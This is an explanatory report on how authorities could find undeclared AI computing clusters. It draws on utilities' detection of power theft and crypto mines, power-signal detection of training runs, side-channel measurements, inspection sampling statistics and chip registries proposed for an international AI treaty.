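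Maine's utility regulators have discussed whether power companies should report sudden increases in electricity use to the police. In ABC News' *Utility company's proposal to rat out hidden marijuana operations to police*, an employee of Central Maine Power describes a customer whose temporary heaters and fans increased consumption a hundredfold after a flood. The company opposes such reporting.

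### Crypto mines in homes and on stolen power

In 2018 the public utility in Chelan County, Washington, looked for unauthorized cryptocurrency miners, partly by watching for large, lasting increases in consumption. Most of the miners it found were paying customers. By March it had identified 28 unauthorized operations and shut down 19 of them. Local reports of how many it found after that range from about three a week to two or three a day.

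These miners paid for their electricity but broke the utility's rules. They ran heavy loads without its approval, often at home, and some exceeded the capacity of their connection. The utility could charge them for wear on its equipment, and could treat the mining as theft because they should have paid more for commercial use. A cluster in a commercial building with an adequate connection would break none of these rules.

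Malaysia's national utility, TNB, detected 5,133 thefts through smart meters between 2021 and 2025, or about one for every 1,100 of its 5.56 million smart meters. The yearly number rose from 379 to 1,900. The total covers every kind of theft, and the government does not say how many were crypto mines. It separately counts mines at 14,489 premises between 2020 and 2025, with losses of 5.14 billion ringgit. Even if every theft detected through a smart meter was a mine, TNB must have found most of the mines in other ways. TNB also inspects meters for tampering, measures the load on some transformers, and uses drones and handheld thermal cameras.

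The next table gives Parshall's data for these and other mines. None of the reports includes a count of false alarms.

| Place | Load | What led to the mines | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chelan County, US | Not stated | Increases in consumption, among other methods | 28 by March 2018 |
| Malaysia | Not stated | Demand spikes, tampering checks, transformer meters, drones | 14,489 premises, 2020–2025 |
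| Irkutsk, Russia | Not stated | Rising consumption and changed load profiles | Over 1,000 cases in 2021 |
| Makhachkala, Russia | 620 machines, perhaps 2 MW | Residents' complaints about voltage | 1 |
| Kazakhstan | About 240 kW per mine | Not stated | 106 |
| Jiangsu, China | About 2.4 kW per internet address | Internet traffic to mining services | 4,502 addresses |

The Makhachkala mine was in a garage under an apartment block and bypassed the meters. It drew perhaps twice as much power as the largest cluster considered here, and residents noticed its effect on their supply. A cluster of any size could be found this way if it overloaded a shared transformer, but not if the utility had installed enough capacity for it.

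In the Russian republic of Dagestan, engineers tested for cryptocurrency mining by cutting off the internet in two villages without warning. The load fell by 3.2 megawatts, equal to about 900 mining machines. This worked because miners need a connection to receive work and submit results. An AI training job inside one building can keep running without the internet, so its load might not fall.

### How often an inspection finds something

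Utilities that look for stolen power publish more about their success than police do. Parshall collected the following results:

| Inspections | Share that found a problem |
|---|---|
| Endesa, Spain, 2024: about 428,000 inspections | 17% found theft |
| Endesa, after tips from the public: 17,500 inspections | At least 20% found theft |
| HEDNO, Greece: 1,155 checks of large customers in tourist areas | At least 17% found theft |
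| CenterPoint, Texas: field visits | 50% to 60% confirmed theft |

Endesa also says that half of the inspections selected with AI find theft. These rates are high partly because theft is fairly common and leaves physical evidence, such as a wire that bypasses the meter. An inspector looking for clusters would start from a list of lawful businesses that use a lot of electricity, few or none of which would have a cluster.

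People on site also produce many of the leads. In Britain, where a typical cannabis farm averages about 16 kilowatts, five energy suppliers recorded where their leads on theft came from in 2013. Meter readers supplied 26%, meter operators 21% and data analysis 8%. Smart meters have probably raised the share from data analysis since then. Meter readers can recognize a tampered meter on sight, but a cluster's meter would look normal.

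### Thermal cameras and what they mistook

The best-known use of a thermal camera to find a cannabis farm led to the US Supreme Court's decision in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). One night in 1992, federal agents scanned Danny Kyllo's home in Oregon from the street. The garage roof and one wall were warmer than the rest of the house and the neighboring homes. The agents used the scan, tips and electricity bills to get a search warrant, and found more than 100 plants.

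The court ruled five to four that the scan was itself a search and normally required a warrant, because it revealed information about the inside of a home using a device that the public did not generally have. The majority distinguished homes from industrial sites, where an earlier decision had allowed aerial photography. The ruling therefore leaves more room for thermal surveys of commercial buildings.

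Kyllo's lamps heated the roof and wall themselves, whereas a similar scan of a cluster would mainly show that its cooling equipment was running.

Police can mistake the heat from computers for that of a cannabis farm, as a raid in England in May 2021 showed. West Midlands Police suspected that an industrial unit in Sandwell, near Birmingham, was being used to grow cannabis. They had reports of people visiting at all hours, had seen wiring and ventilation ducts, and had detected a lot of heat with a drone. Inside they found about 100 computers mining bitcoin on stolen electricity. At the power ratings of recent mining machines, a hundred would draw around 350 kilowatts, about the same as 200 H100s with cooling.

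The camera had correctly detected a large heat source, and the other signs were real too. But the signs fitted a crypto mine as well as a cannabis farm, and would also have fitted an AI cluster, so police learned which it was only by going in.

### What carries over to AI clusters

These cases leave little doubt that customer meters can register a hidden load of 4 to 40 kilowatts, or that a utility can screen large numbers of customers for one. The same screening is less certain to lead to an AI cluster. Parshall acknowledges that almost all the cases involved theft or a residential account used for business, so the utility had its own reason to look. A utility has no such reason to investigate a business that pays for its power, so a regulator would have to order the search.

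Parshall also points out that a 16-chip cluster uses about seven times as much electricity as Sacramento's threshold. But that threshold, an average load of 3.8 kilowatts, was for homes and is about three times the national household average. The cluster's 26 kilowatts would be extraordinary in a home but not in a commercial building, since about one in six American commercial buildings averages more than 25 kilowatts.

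Sacramento's second filter has no exact equivalent for AI clusters either. Its 12- and 18-hour lighting cycles are specific to cannabis growing, and only one in 1,200 high users matched them in October 2023. The nearest test for a cluster is a flat load. About one in 130 buildings in Parshall's sample passed that test, and the share is probably higher among businesses in general.

Inspectors looking for AI clusters may also need to find a larger share of hidden loads than a utility does. BC Hydro met its target and recovered much of its lost revenue by cutting theft by 80%. The remaining 175 gigawatt-hours a year could still have lit roughly 600 to 1,000 farms. If inspectors missed the same share of undeclared clusters, those left might be enough for a prohibited training run.

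Nobody knows how many farms and mines these searches missed, but a few estimates suggest the number can be large. Parshall calculated that before smart meters, BC Hydro was catching perhaps a tenth of the farms that stole power each year. Iranian officials said they had seized 240,000 mining machines in three years and estimated that about 700,000 were still running. China ordered a nationwide search for mines in September 2021, using electricity data and site visits. In data that Cambridge University collects from mining services, the country's share of bitcoin computing rose from almost nothing that August to 22% in September. Cambridge interpreted this as a sign of substantial underground mining.

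Such estimates are possible because stolen power appears in a utility's losses and cryptocurrency miners send their results to outside services. A cluster whose operator pays for the electricity and trains a model in private leaves neither trace, so estimating how many such clusters a search had missed would require other evidence, such as records of chip sales.

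## Signals that could show a building's load is AI computing

A steady electrical load can put a building on an inspector's list, but so can the loads of cold stores, telephone exchanges and small data centers. To distinguish an AI cluster from these from outside, the inspector needs a signal that comes from the computing itself. Most research on such signals is about how a cluster's power draw rises and falls while it trains a model.

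### The rhythm of training

When many chips train one model, they all repeat the same cycle. Each chip uses its share of the data to calculate how the model should change. The chips then exchange their results so that they all start the next cycle with the same model. Calculating takes more power than exchanging, and the chips switch between the two at the same time, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls with each cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes cycles of about one second. Calculation fills 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange.

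A power spectrum shows how much of the variation in a load occurs at each frequency. A load that repeats once a second produces a narrow peak, called a line, at 1 hertz (Hz). Inference normally produces no steady line because its variation spreads over a wide range of frequencies. New prompts arrive at random times, and the servers add new requests and drop finished ones at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. An inspector who looks for a line could therefore find a cluster that trains models but would usually miss one that only runs them.

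Ordinary interval meters cannot show the rhythm. A meter needs at least two readings per cycle, or two a second for a one-second cycle, but an interval meter averages hundreds or thousands of cycles into each reading. In one job that Parshall analyzed, the power draw of 16 chips swung by about 2.4 kilowatts every 10 seconds. An unfinished cycle at the end of a 15-minute interval would change that interval's average by only about 6 watts.

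Some equipment utilities already use could provide more frequent readings. According to Parshall, one meter for large customers can record the load every three seconds, and many feeder relays can report 1 to 60 times a second, though utilities usually collect feeder readings only every few seconds. Kimpson and colleagues suggest clamping a separate power meter onto the site's supply cable. An inspector would need access to the cable but not to the computers.

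### Detection in simulated data

The rhythm drifts, which makes the line harder to find. Each cycle ends only when the slowest chip finishes, so one overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole cluster for seconds or hours. To follow the line as it moves, Kimpson and colleagues use a method that engineers developed for sonar and astronomers later used to search for gravitational waves.

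The program cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates a spectrum for each. It gives every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz a contrast, which is the logarithm of the power at that frequency divided by the median power in the band. It then finds the path from frame to frame with the highest score:

score = (sum of contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames

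The score is reduced for each frequency step of 0.0625 Hz that a peak moves between frames. A real line scores well because it has high contrast in every frame and moves slowly, while the deductions lower the score of random peaks, which jump between frequencies. In one example, simulated inference scored 0.73, below the alarm level of about 0.91.

The team tested the program on 200 simulated recordings of undisguised training and 200 of inference, with the alarm level set for 1% false alarms. It detected every training run when the rhythm drifted little and 96% when the drift was greatest. A simpler test, which looks for a signal at a fixed frequency, detected 98% of steady rhythms but only 23% of those that drifted by 0.4 Hz.

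These results require a fairly fast meter. Detection stayed near 100% with two readings a second but fell to 33% with one. It was 94% when the meter averaged its readings over half a second and 32% when it averaged them over a full second.

A false alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording would mean about three false alarms a day at every site. Combining a whole day's recordings into one result reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days in which no training took place.

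This test used no power readings from a real site. The training model is based on published measurements, but the team wrote its own model of inference and did not check it against measured power. One job accounts for 90% of the simulated site's peak computing power, and smaller AI jobs account for the rest. The simulation includes no elevators, ovens or freezers. The simulated site therefore resembles a separately metered cluster much more than a few racks in an office building.

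### Recorded jobs on real building loads

The training jobs that Parshall added to recordings of real building loads had cycles of 10 to 16 seconds (0.06 to 0.10 Hz). These frequencies are below the band that Kimpson and colleagues searched. Other reported cycles range from about one second to tens of seconds. Parshall found no measurement for a 16-chip cluster training a language model from scratch, so a detector for small clusters would have to cover the whole range. Cycles of 10 to 16 seconds need only one reading every 5 to 8 seconds, but the detector has to analyze longer stretches of data to find them.

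Parshall's program easily found the rhythm of a 16-chip cluster on one phase, but when the load was spread evenly over three, its results varied even at a single building's meter. One job, which adapted an existing language model, stood out from the false alarms in only one of three seasons, and then in 32% of hours. The program found another job, with a swing about three times as large, in every hour in winter and summer but in only 3% of hours in March. It was ignoring 63% of its search band because other equipment had pulsed at so many frequencies during the program's first week.

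Larger clusters are easier to find. In an earlier version of the test, Parshall calculated how large a three-phase cluster had to be for the program to find the first job in 80% of hours. The cluster needed about 35 chips on a 724-kVA line at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and roughly 145 to 175 on the Caltech campus supply. Parshall assumed that the swing grows in proportion to the number of chips, which may not be true for large clusters.

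A standard formula for setting the alarm level failed on the real recordings. At Berkeley, it predicted about 0.1 false-alarm hours in 120, but there were between 37 and 110. The formula assumes that the background stays the same from hour to hour, but real equipment switches on and off. This is a reason to doubt that the 1% rate in the simulations would carry over to a real building.

Parshall set later alarm levels from each meter's past readings. Kimpson and colleagues also recommend using readings from periods without training, but an inspector may not know when those periods were at a suspected site. As an alternative, they suggest generating artificial comparison data from the readings.

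### Other loads with a similar rhythm

A line in the spectrum shows that a building's load repeats, but not that the load is AI training. Kimpson and colleagues tested three detection programs on simulated loads that repeat without training a model. These included a power controller, a non-AI program that ran in cycles, and inference requests sent at regular intervals. All three detection programs classified each of these loads as training at least 97% of the time.

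The table compares training with other loads that Parshall and Kimpson and colleagues examined:

| Load | Rhythm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training, in the simulations | 0.5–1.5 Hz | Model based on published measurements |
| Training, in Parshall's logs | 0.06–0.10 Hz | Recorded chip power |
| Power management in an Nvidia A100 chip | 0.31–0.45 Hz when the load varies | Measured |
| Equipment at Lawrence Berkeley | 1.00, about 1.17, 3.17 and 10 Hz, on and off | Measured |
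| Printer heater | 1.4 Hz, only while printing | Modeled |
| Motors | Below 0.05 Hz | Modeled |
| Crypto mine, charger or inference | No line | Modeled |

Two of the frequencies at Berkeley fall inside the band that Kimpson and colleagues searched, so ordinary equipment could set off their detector. Watching for longer should help, because in Parshall's models only the training job kept the same spectral lines for a full hour. The models also suggest that the rhythm of the load could distinguish a training cluster from a crypto mine, whose average load can look just as flat. But Parshall calculated these results from typical appliances and found no published spectrum of a real feeder to check them against.

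Batch inference, in which servers process saved-up requests together, may also produce a rhythm like training's. That would be a false alarm for an inspector looking for banned training runs, but a correct detection for one looking for undeclared clusters.

### Probes on a chip's power cable

Measurements at the chip are much more detailed. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The probe senses the magnetic field of the changing current, and they recorded its signal about 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings: 510 of training, 170 of inference, and 250 of an idle chip or non-AI work such as sorting numbers. The AI recordings came from 17 language models.

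A program first decided whether each recording was AI work, and then whether it was training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on models left out of its training data. Guessing "training" every time would have been right 55% of the time. The clearest sign of training was a short dip in power when the chip updates the model, a step that mainly uses memory. Accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second, but that rate is thousands of times higher than that of the meter in the simulations.

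All the recordings came from a single chip. The inference runs processed prompts but generated no text, so a chip that answers users might produce a different signal.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same type of chip but needed no examples of training. Kimpson's program learns the current pattern of the declared work and raises an alarm when the current differs. In tests on 23.4 hours of recordings, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the inspector must first record every kind of work the owner has declared. When the program had learned only from text generation, it was in alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

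Both methods suit declared clusters, where the inspector wants to know what the chips are doing. They add little to a search for undeclared ones, because anyone who can attach a probe inside a server can also look at the chips.

### Sound and vibration

The fans, pumps and compressors that cool a cluster make noise and shake the ground slightly. Researchers have studied such signals at the High Flux Isotope Reactor, a research reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. For *An Assessment of Persistent Acoustic Monitoring of a Nuclear Reactor* (2023), Cárdenas, Takazawa and colleagues recorded low-frequency sound 69, 101 and 914 meters from a corner of the reactor's cooling towers. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports that researchers using both sound and ground-vibration data could predict whether the reactor was on or off with 98% accuracy.

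The sensors recorded the machinery around the reactor, not the nuclear reaction. The Seismological Society of America's *Nuclear Reactor Power Levels Can Be Monitored Using Seismic, Acoustic Data* attributes the signals to equipment such as the cooling tower's fans and pumps. Cárdenas, Garcés and colleagues also detected cranes, doors and vehicles at the site.

A small cluster would be much quieter than the reactor. The reactor's power is 85 megawatts, according to *Monitoring Power Levels of a Nuclear Reactor with Seismo-Acoustic Signals*. That is about 530 times the heat from 100 H100s and their cooling. If noise is proportional to heat and spreads evenly, that cluster's cooling would be as loud at 40 meters as the reactor's was at 914 meters.

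At that range, a sensor could help confirm that a building's cooling runs through winter nights, but it could not show what is being cooled. The noise probably does not follow the training cycle either, because, according to Parshall, the power used by fans and cooling does not. Searching a country by sound would mean placing a sensor near every candidate building. Only one of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared lists geophysical sensing.

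### Electromagnetic emissions

Chips also give off weak radio signals that vary with the work the chips do. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) picked up these signals from five types of consumer graphics card from up to 6 meters away, including through walls. The signals changed as the card moved from one layer of a model to the next, which let a program identify the number and types of layers with 97.6% accuracy. *Kraken* (2026) describes measurements on another consumer card from 25 centimeters away, and from one meter through glass.

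This signal would be stronger evidence of AI computing than fan noise because it depends on the model. But these tests used consumer cards, and a rack has dozens of accelerators in metal cases. The accelerators' signals would overlap. Magnetic signals are cleaner, but Xiao and colleagues say a sensor must be within millimeters of the card's power line to read them.

The method's range is too short for a wide search. A circle with a radius of 6 meters covers about 113 square meters, so covering a city of 1,000 square kilometers would take almost nine million of them. An inspector who already suspected a particular room could try the method from the corridor outside.

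### Network traffic

Two of the eight proposals list cyber or signals intelligence, which could include monitoring a building's internet traffic. Distance matters little here, but the investigator needs access to the connection or to the internet provider's records. If the traffic is encrypted, it shows only how much data moves, when, and between which addresses.

Monitoring the data that leaves a building worked for detecting crypto mines in Jiangsu, but it would probably miss a cluster that trains a model in one building, because such a cluster may send very little data outside.

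Sites that share a training run have to exchange updates to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one uncompressed update at two bytes per parameter would be 140 gigabytes and would take about 19 minutes to send at one gigabit per second. Repeated transfers of that size between the same addresses would justify a closer look, but a company's nightly backups could produce the same pattern.

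A cluster that handles queries from the public sends and receives data constantly, but text uses little bandwidth. A cluster generating 100,000 words a second would send about 5 megabits per second, roughly as much as one high-definition video stream. The number of users connecting to the building would be more revealing than the volume of traffic, but an ordinary web server also has many users. Traffic between the chips would be far more revealing, because it includes the data they exchange in every training cycle, but recording it requires a tap inside the building.

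## From suspicious buildings to inspections: how many sites must be searched

Signals measured from outside can shorten a list of suspicious buildings, but none reliably identifies a small cluster, so inspectors eventually have to go inside. The number of visits needed depends mainly on how many ordinary buildings look similar and on whether the inspectors are looking for one particular cluster or any one of several.

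### How many suspects one flag leaves

The base rate is the share of candidate buildings that really contain an undeclared cluster. Suppose that one separately metered cluster of 16 H100s is training a model somewhere among the 943,000 American commercial buildings that average more than 25 kilowatts. The base rate is then about one in a million. An inspector with access to meter data flags every building whose load factor is above 0.9 in a typical month. Parshall found that 0.8% of a sample of buildings passed this test, which gives:

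943,000 × 0.008 ≈ 7,500 flagged buildings

If the cluster is on the list, each flagged building has about a 1 in 7,500 chance of being the right one. Flagging improves the inspector's odds 125-fold, but more than 99.9% of the flagged buildings are false alarms.

The 0.8% is only illustrative, because Parshall measured it on larger buildings. If the true share were 3%, the list would have about 28,000 buildings.

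The example also assumes that the flagged buildings include the one with the cluster. If 80% of clusters have a load factor above 0.9, an inspector who visits every flagged building has only an 80% chance of finding the cluster.

### What a second method adds

Suppose that a second method flags 5% of ordinary buildings, and that buildings with flat loads are no more likely than others to trigger it. The two methods are then independent, and the inspector can multiply their false alarm rates:

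943,000 × 0.008 × 0.05 ≈ 380 buildings

A third independent method with the same rate would leave about 19. Inspectors could visit that many in a week or two.

The fractions of buildings that two methods flag can't be multiplied like this when both methods respond to the same property of a building. A thermal camera survey for cooling equipment that runs every winter night might flag 5% of all commercial buildings. But a building with a flat load gives off heat at a steady rate, so the survey would probably flag most of the 7,500 buildings already on the list. If it flagged 80% of them, the list would shrink only to 6,000.

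Koopmanschap and Barten describe pictures and power monitoring as independent channels, and conclude that using both narrows the candidates more than using either alone. The conclusion is reasonable, but it is doubtful that the channels are independent, because a picture mostly shows cooling equipment, whose size depends on how much power the building uses. A cold store, for example, can have both a flat load and large chillers, so both channels can flag it. Sales records for AI chips are closer to independent, since a cold store has no more reason than an office to buy them.

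Requiring a building to trigger two methods also misses more clusters. If two independent methods each catch 80% of clusters, only 64% of clusters trigger both. An inspector could instead visit every building that triggers at least one method, which would cover 96% of clusters but lengthen the list to about 54,000 buildings.

### One cluster or many

Inspectors who can't visit every candidate can choose some at random. Suppose that *n* clusters are in different buildings and the inspectors visit a share *p* of the candidates. Each cluster escapes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them escape with probability of about (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to equal 0.05, so:

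*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Clusters among the candidates | Share to inspect | Visits on a list of 7,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 7,100 |
| 2 | 78% | 5,800 |
| 10 | 26% | 1,900 |
| 100 | 3% | 220 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 22 |

A small sample is enough when there are many clusters and inspectors need to find only one. This suits a search for a single training run spread over many sites. According to *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), by MIRI, the research institute behind the draft treaty, such a run would need tens of thousands of sites under the treaty's limits, and technicians would have to visit each one. Inspectors who found one site might also find evidence linking it to the others. MIRI added the treaty's memory threshold after simulating such runs, and expects the threshold to increase the number of sites they need fivefold.

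A cluster that runs a finished model needs no partner sites. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model of roughly 600 billion parameters at two bytes each. There may be only one such cluster, and then the chance of finding it equals the share of candidate sites inspected, so a 95% chance requires inspecting 95% of them. Results about training spread over a hundred sites therefore don't apply to it.

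They also don't apply to many unrelated clusters if the goal is to find all of them, as it is under an agreement that requires owners to declare every cluster above a threshold. If inspectors visit a fraction *p* of the candidates, the chance of finding all *n* clusters is *p*^*n*. For 100 unrelated clusters, they would have to visit 99.95% of the candidates to have a 95% chance of finding them all.

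### Clusters inside larger buildings

The load-factor flag doesn't work for hosted clusters, so Parshall estimates how many random inspections a search for them would need. The estimate assumes that a utility would notice any cluster that made up more than a fifth of its host's load. To go unnoticed, a 16-chip cluster would then need a host that averages at least 128 kilowatts, and about 235,000 American sites do.

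Parshall gives the inspectors two years, which is about the longest training run worth starting under an agreement that slowed AI progress. Chips, methods and budgets improve while a run is under way, so a very long run loses to one that starts later with better means. The longest worthwhile run is:

*T* = 1 ÷ (growth of computing per dollar + growth of algorithmic efficiency + growth of spending)

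Parshall assumes yearly growth of 6%, 50% and 3%. Converted to continuous rates, these add up to 0.49 per year, so *T* is about two years. At today's much faster rates, *T* would be about four and a half months.

The next table shows how many sites a run would need to finish in two years, and how many inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. It assumes that computing speed, not memory, limits the run.

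| Total training | 16-chip clusters | 128-chip clusters | 2,048-chip clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 sites, 24,112 inspections | 2 sites, 8,239 inspections | 1 site, 329 inspections |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 sites, 2,649 inspections | 18 sites, 1,627 inspections | 1 site, 329 inspections |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 sites, 267 inspections | 174 sites, 181 inspections | 12 sites, 77 inspections |

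For comparison, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules, conducts about 30,000 inspections a year. Every number in the table is lower, and Parshall concludes that the task is manageable, though not perfectly so.

The table is much less encouraging about finding small clusters that work alone. For the two larger sizes, the host numbers below follow from Parshall's inspection counts. The last column applies the 95% rule to a single cluster.

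| Cluster | Load | Smallest host, average load | Possible hosts | Inspections a year to find one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 26 kW | 128 kW | 235,000 | 112,000 |
| 128 H100s | 205 kW | 1 MW | 21,000 | 10,000 |
| 2,048 H100s | 3.3 MW | 16 MW | 700 | 330 |

A single hosted cluster of 2,048 chips is easy to find by random inspection because so few sites could power it. Finding a single 128-chip cluster would take about a third as many inspections as OSHA makes, and finding a single 16-chip cluster would take nearly four times as many as OSHA makes. The practical limit for random inspection therefore lies somewhere between 16 and 128 chips.

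Parshall's table also starts at 10^25 FLOP, ten times the draft treaty's limit on training compute. On the same assumptions, two 16-chip clusters could reach that limit in two years. Finding at least one of them would take about 91,000 inspections a year.

### How far the assumptions hold

Under the one-fifth rule, every site whose load is less than five times the cluster's counts as cleared. Parshall tested this with a simple screen that flags a customer whose monthly consumption rises by at least 20% and stays up for six months. Parshall added a simulated 16-chip cluster to the records of 804 meters and used the ratio of cluster load to host load to represent larger clusters. Among customers whose load was one to five times the cluster's, the screen missed 17% to 26% of the clusters. There are three to seven times as many of these customers as possible hosts left by the rule, so the misses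 roughly double the number of random inspections needed.

The same screen flagged 17 of the 804 meters when no cluster was present. At that rate, it would flag about 26,000 of the 1.22 million American accounts whose average consumption is at least that of a 16-chip cluster. Requiring the load factor to rise as well cut the false alarms from 17 to 4, but missed about half to two-thirds of the clusters the simple screen caught. Other methods may do better, but nobody has measured their performance. A screen for rising consumption also can't find a cluster that was already running when the records began.

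Parshall's main numbers assume that a visit to the right building always succeeds, but no evidence exists on how often it would. Scher and colleagues expect an inspector inside a large data center to recognize it immediately, but one rack of accelerators in a hospital's server room is easier to overlook. If only half of such visits succeed, a search for a run spread over many sites takes twice as many inspections. Combined with the sites that the simple screen misses, this raises the total to about four times Parshall's. The search for 131 sites would then take about 10,600 inspections a year, still well below OSHA's number, but the search for 13 sites would take more than 90,000.

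For a single cluster, a low success rate adds more inspections, because inspectors have to return to buildings they have already visited. With a 50% success rate, the chance of having missed the cluster after four complete rounds is still 0.5^4, or 6.25%. Getting it down to 5% takes 4.4 rounds. Even more may be needed, because an inspector who overlooks a rack once may well overlook it again.

The inspectors also have to know how large the clusters are, because cluster size determines which hosts they draw from. Parshall estimates that without knowing the size, they would need about 40,000 inspections a year for a run of 10^25 FLOP, 6,700 for 10^26 and 800 for 10^27.

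The comparison with OSHA covers only the number of visits, not the work each one involves. A site that averages more than 128 kilowatts may be a hospital, a factory or a university building with several computer rooms, and nearly all the owners would be innocent. Verification researchers take intrusion into account. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 ways to check limits on research and ranks them by weighing effectiveness against drawbacks such as difficulty and loss of privacy.

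A government could settle for less than 95%. Parshall borrows a rule from the theory of inspections, under which a rational violator goes ahead only if:

chance of discovery < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

A 50% chance of discovery is enough to deter a violation if the gain from it equals the penalty, but a 95% chance is needed if the gain is 19 times the penalty. Even a 50% chance of finding a single 16-chip hosted cluster would require about 59,000 inspections a year.

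These estimates are therefore fairly strong evidence that random inspections could expose a large training run spread over a hundred or more sites. They don't support the same conclusion for a single hosted cluster near the treaty's threshold, unless other information first shortens the list of hosts.

### Where each method stops working

Koopmanschap and Barten rate the main search methods at four sizes, assuming about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent and an owner who makes no effort to hide the site. The table below summarizes their ratings and reasons.

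| Method | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | Works | Works | Doubtful, since the chillers look like those on hospitals and hotels | Fails, since nothing outside is distinctive | No permission |
| Aerial pictures | Works | Works | Doubtful, despite finer detail | Fails | Access to airspace |
| Power monitoring | Works | Partly works, but factories and crypto mines have similar loads | Partly works, but cold stores and hospitals have similar loads | Fails, since many ordinary customers have similar loads | The utility's help |
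| Public records, sales data and informants | Works | Works | Partly works, with fewer staff and records | Partly works, with fewer still | Varies |

The limit for satellites rests largely on Clymer's classifier, which had only four sites below 10 megawatts to find. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research doesn't reflect, and they set no size limits for sound, vibration or internet traffic. They also judge only what is technically possible, so a law protecting customer data, for example, could prevent a search from finding clusters that the table implies are detectable.

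Deliberate concealment raises all of these limits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that it could let even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents go undetected.

The rating for power monitoring at 100 H100-equivalents is too pessimistic in one case, where a separately metered cluster trains around the clock and inspectors can read the country's meters. Checking a list of 7,500 flat loads would then take about 3,600 visits a year for two years, an eighth of the number OSHA makes annually. Even a list three times as long would be feasible to check.

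### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Most proposals don't depend on finding small sites from outside. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of where AI chips are, and six include tracking of chip production.

Scher and Thiergart argue for this approach partly because a government could probably keep a site of 5,000 chips secret. It draws about 6 megawatts, which many existing data centers could supply, and several such sites could share one training run.

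They also point out that an agreement about AI concerns AI chips, which most data centers don't have. They cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that AI used less than 20% of data centers' electricity, though its share has probably grown since then. An inspector working through a list of data centers would spend much of the time at irrelevant sites, some of which run classified government networks, and would still end up counting chips at the relevant ones.

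Their last argument is that few companies can make the chips. Fewer than 20 factories produce them, according to Scher and Thiergart. Koopmanschap and Barten add that one company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that accelerators need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies could count new chips before anyone installed them in an ordinary building.

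A registry needs a starting count and a way to check that chips stay where their owners declared them. Inspectors could count the chips in each data center and install cameras. A chip could instead prove its rough location by answering messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be less than 150 kilometers away. This method is accurate enough to show that a chip has left the country, but not to show which building it is in. It also requires chips that keep their digital signatures secure, and Scher and Thiergart think today's chips probably need better protection.

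Scher and Thiergart also recommend watching data center construction. They think searching for data centers may be enough for a government enforcing rules only at home. Their preference for chips is strongest when the possible violator is another state.

Tracking also depends less on cluster size. An inspector at a factory counts every chip, whether the buyer wants 16 or 16,000. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect tracking to keep working as thresholds fall, although small numbers of chips would be easier to divert during transport.

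### The chips already sold

A registry that begins at the factory misses chips already shipped. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

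A million chips could form 62,500 clusters of 16. This is an upper limit, since many of the chips are probably in ordinary use at companies that never appeared in a public record. But to rule out a single undeclared cluster at the treaty's threshold, a registry would have to account for all but about 16 of the 20.2 million chips. Knowing who owns the chips isn't enough to locate them either, because a company can keep its chips in several buildings or rent space in someone else's.

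Smuggling widens the gap. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would fill more than 6,000 clusters of 16.

To close the gap, Scher and colleagues propose requiring owners to report their clusters to a registry and checking the reports against several years of sales records from chip and server makers. They also propose that governments buy broken chips, so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere, and pay owners to move their chips into monitored facilities. They expect the registry to cover most chips quickly but to take longer to cover most clusters, because a few very large sites hold most of the chips.

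If production tracking works, the problem should at least stop growing. Koopmanschap and Barten note that inspectors would then need to search only for hidden sites using chips sold before the agreement began. The stock of those chips would shrink as they failed.

### Inspections, informants and the smallest clusters

Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method would be for a government searching its own territory and for other states checking on it. At the two smallest sizes the treaty covers, the useful methods depend on records, people and access:

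| Method | Own territory, 100 H100-equivalents | Own territory, 16 | Other states, 100 | Other states, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | High | High | High | High |
| Sales and supply records | Some | Some | High | High |
| Inspections | High | Some | High | Some |
| Payments for handing over chips | High | High | Some | Some |
| Interviews and human intelligence | High | Some | Some | Some |
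| Black-market monitoring | High | High | High | High |
| Undercover operations | High | High | None | None |
| Whistleblowers | Some | Some | High | High |

"Some" means a method could help, but inspectors can't rely on it. The high rating for mandatory reporting applies only to owners who comply.

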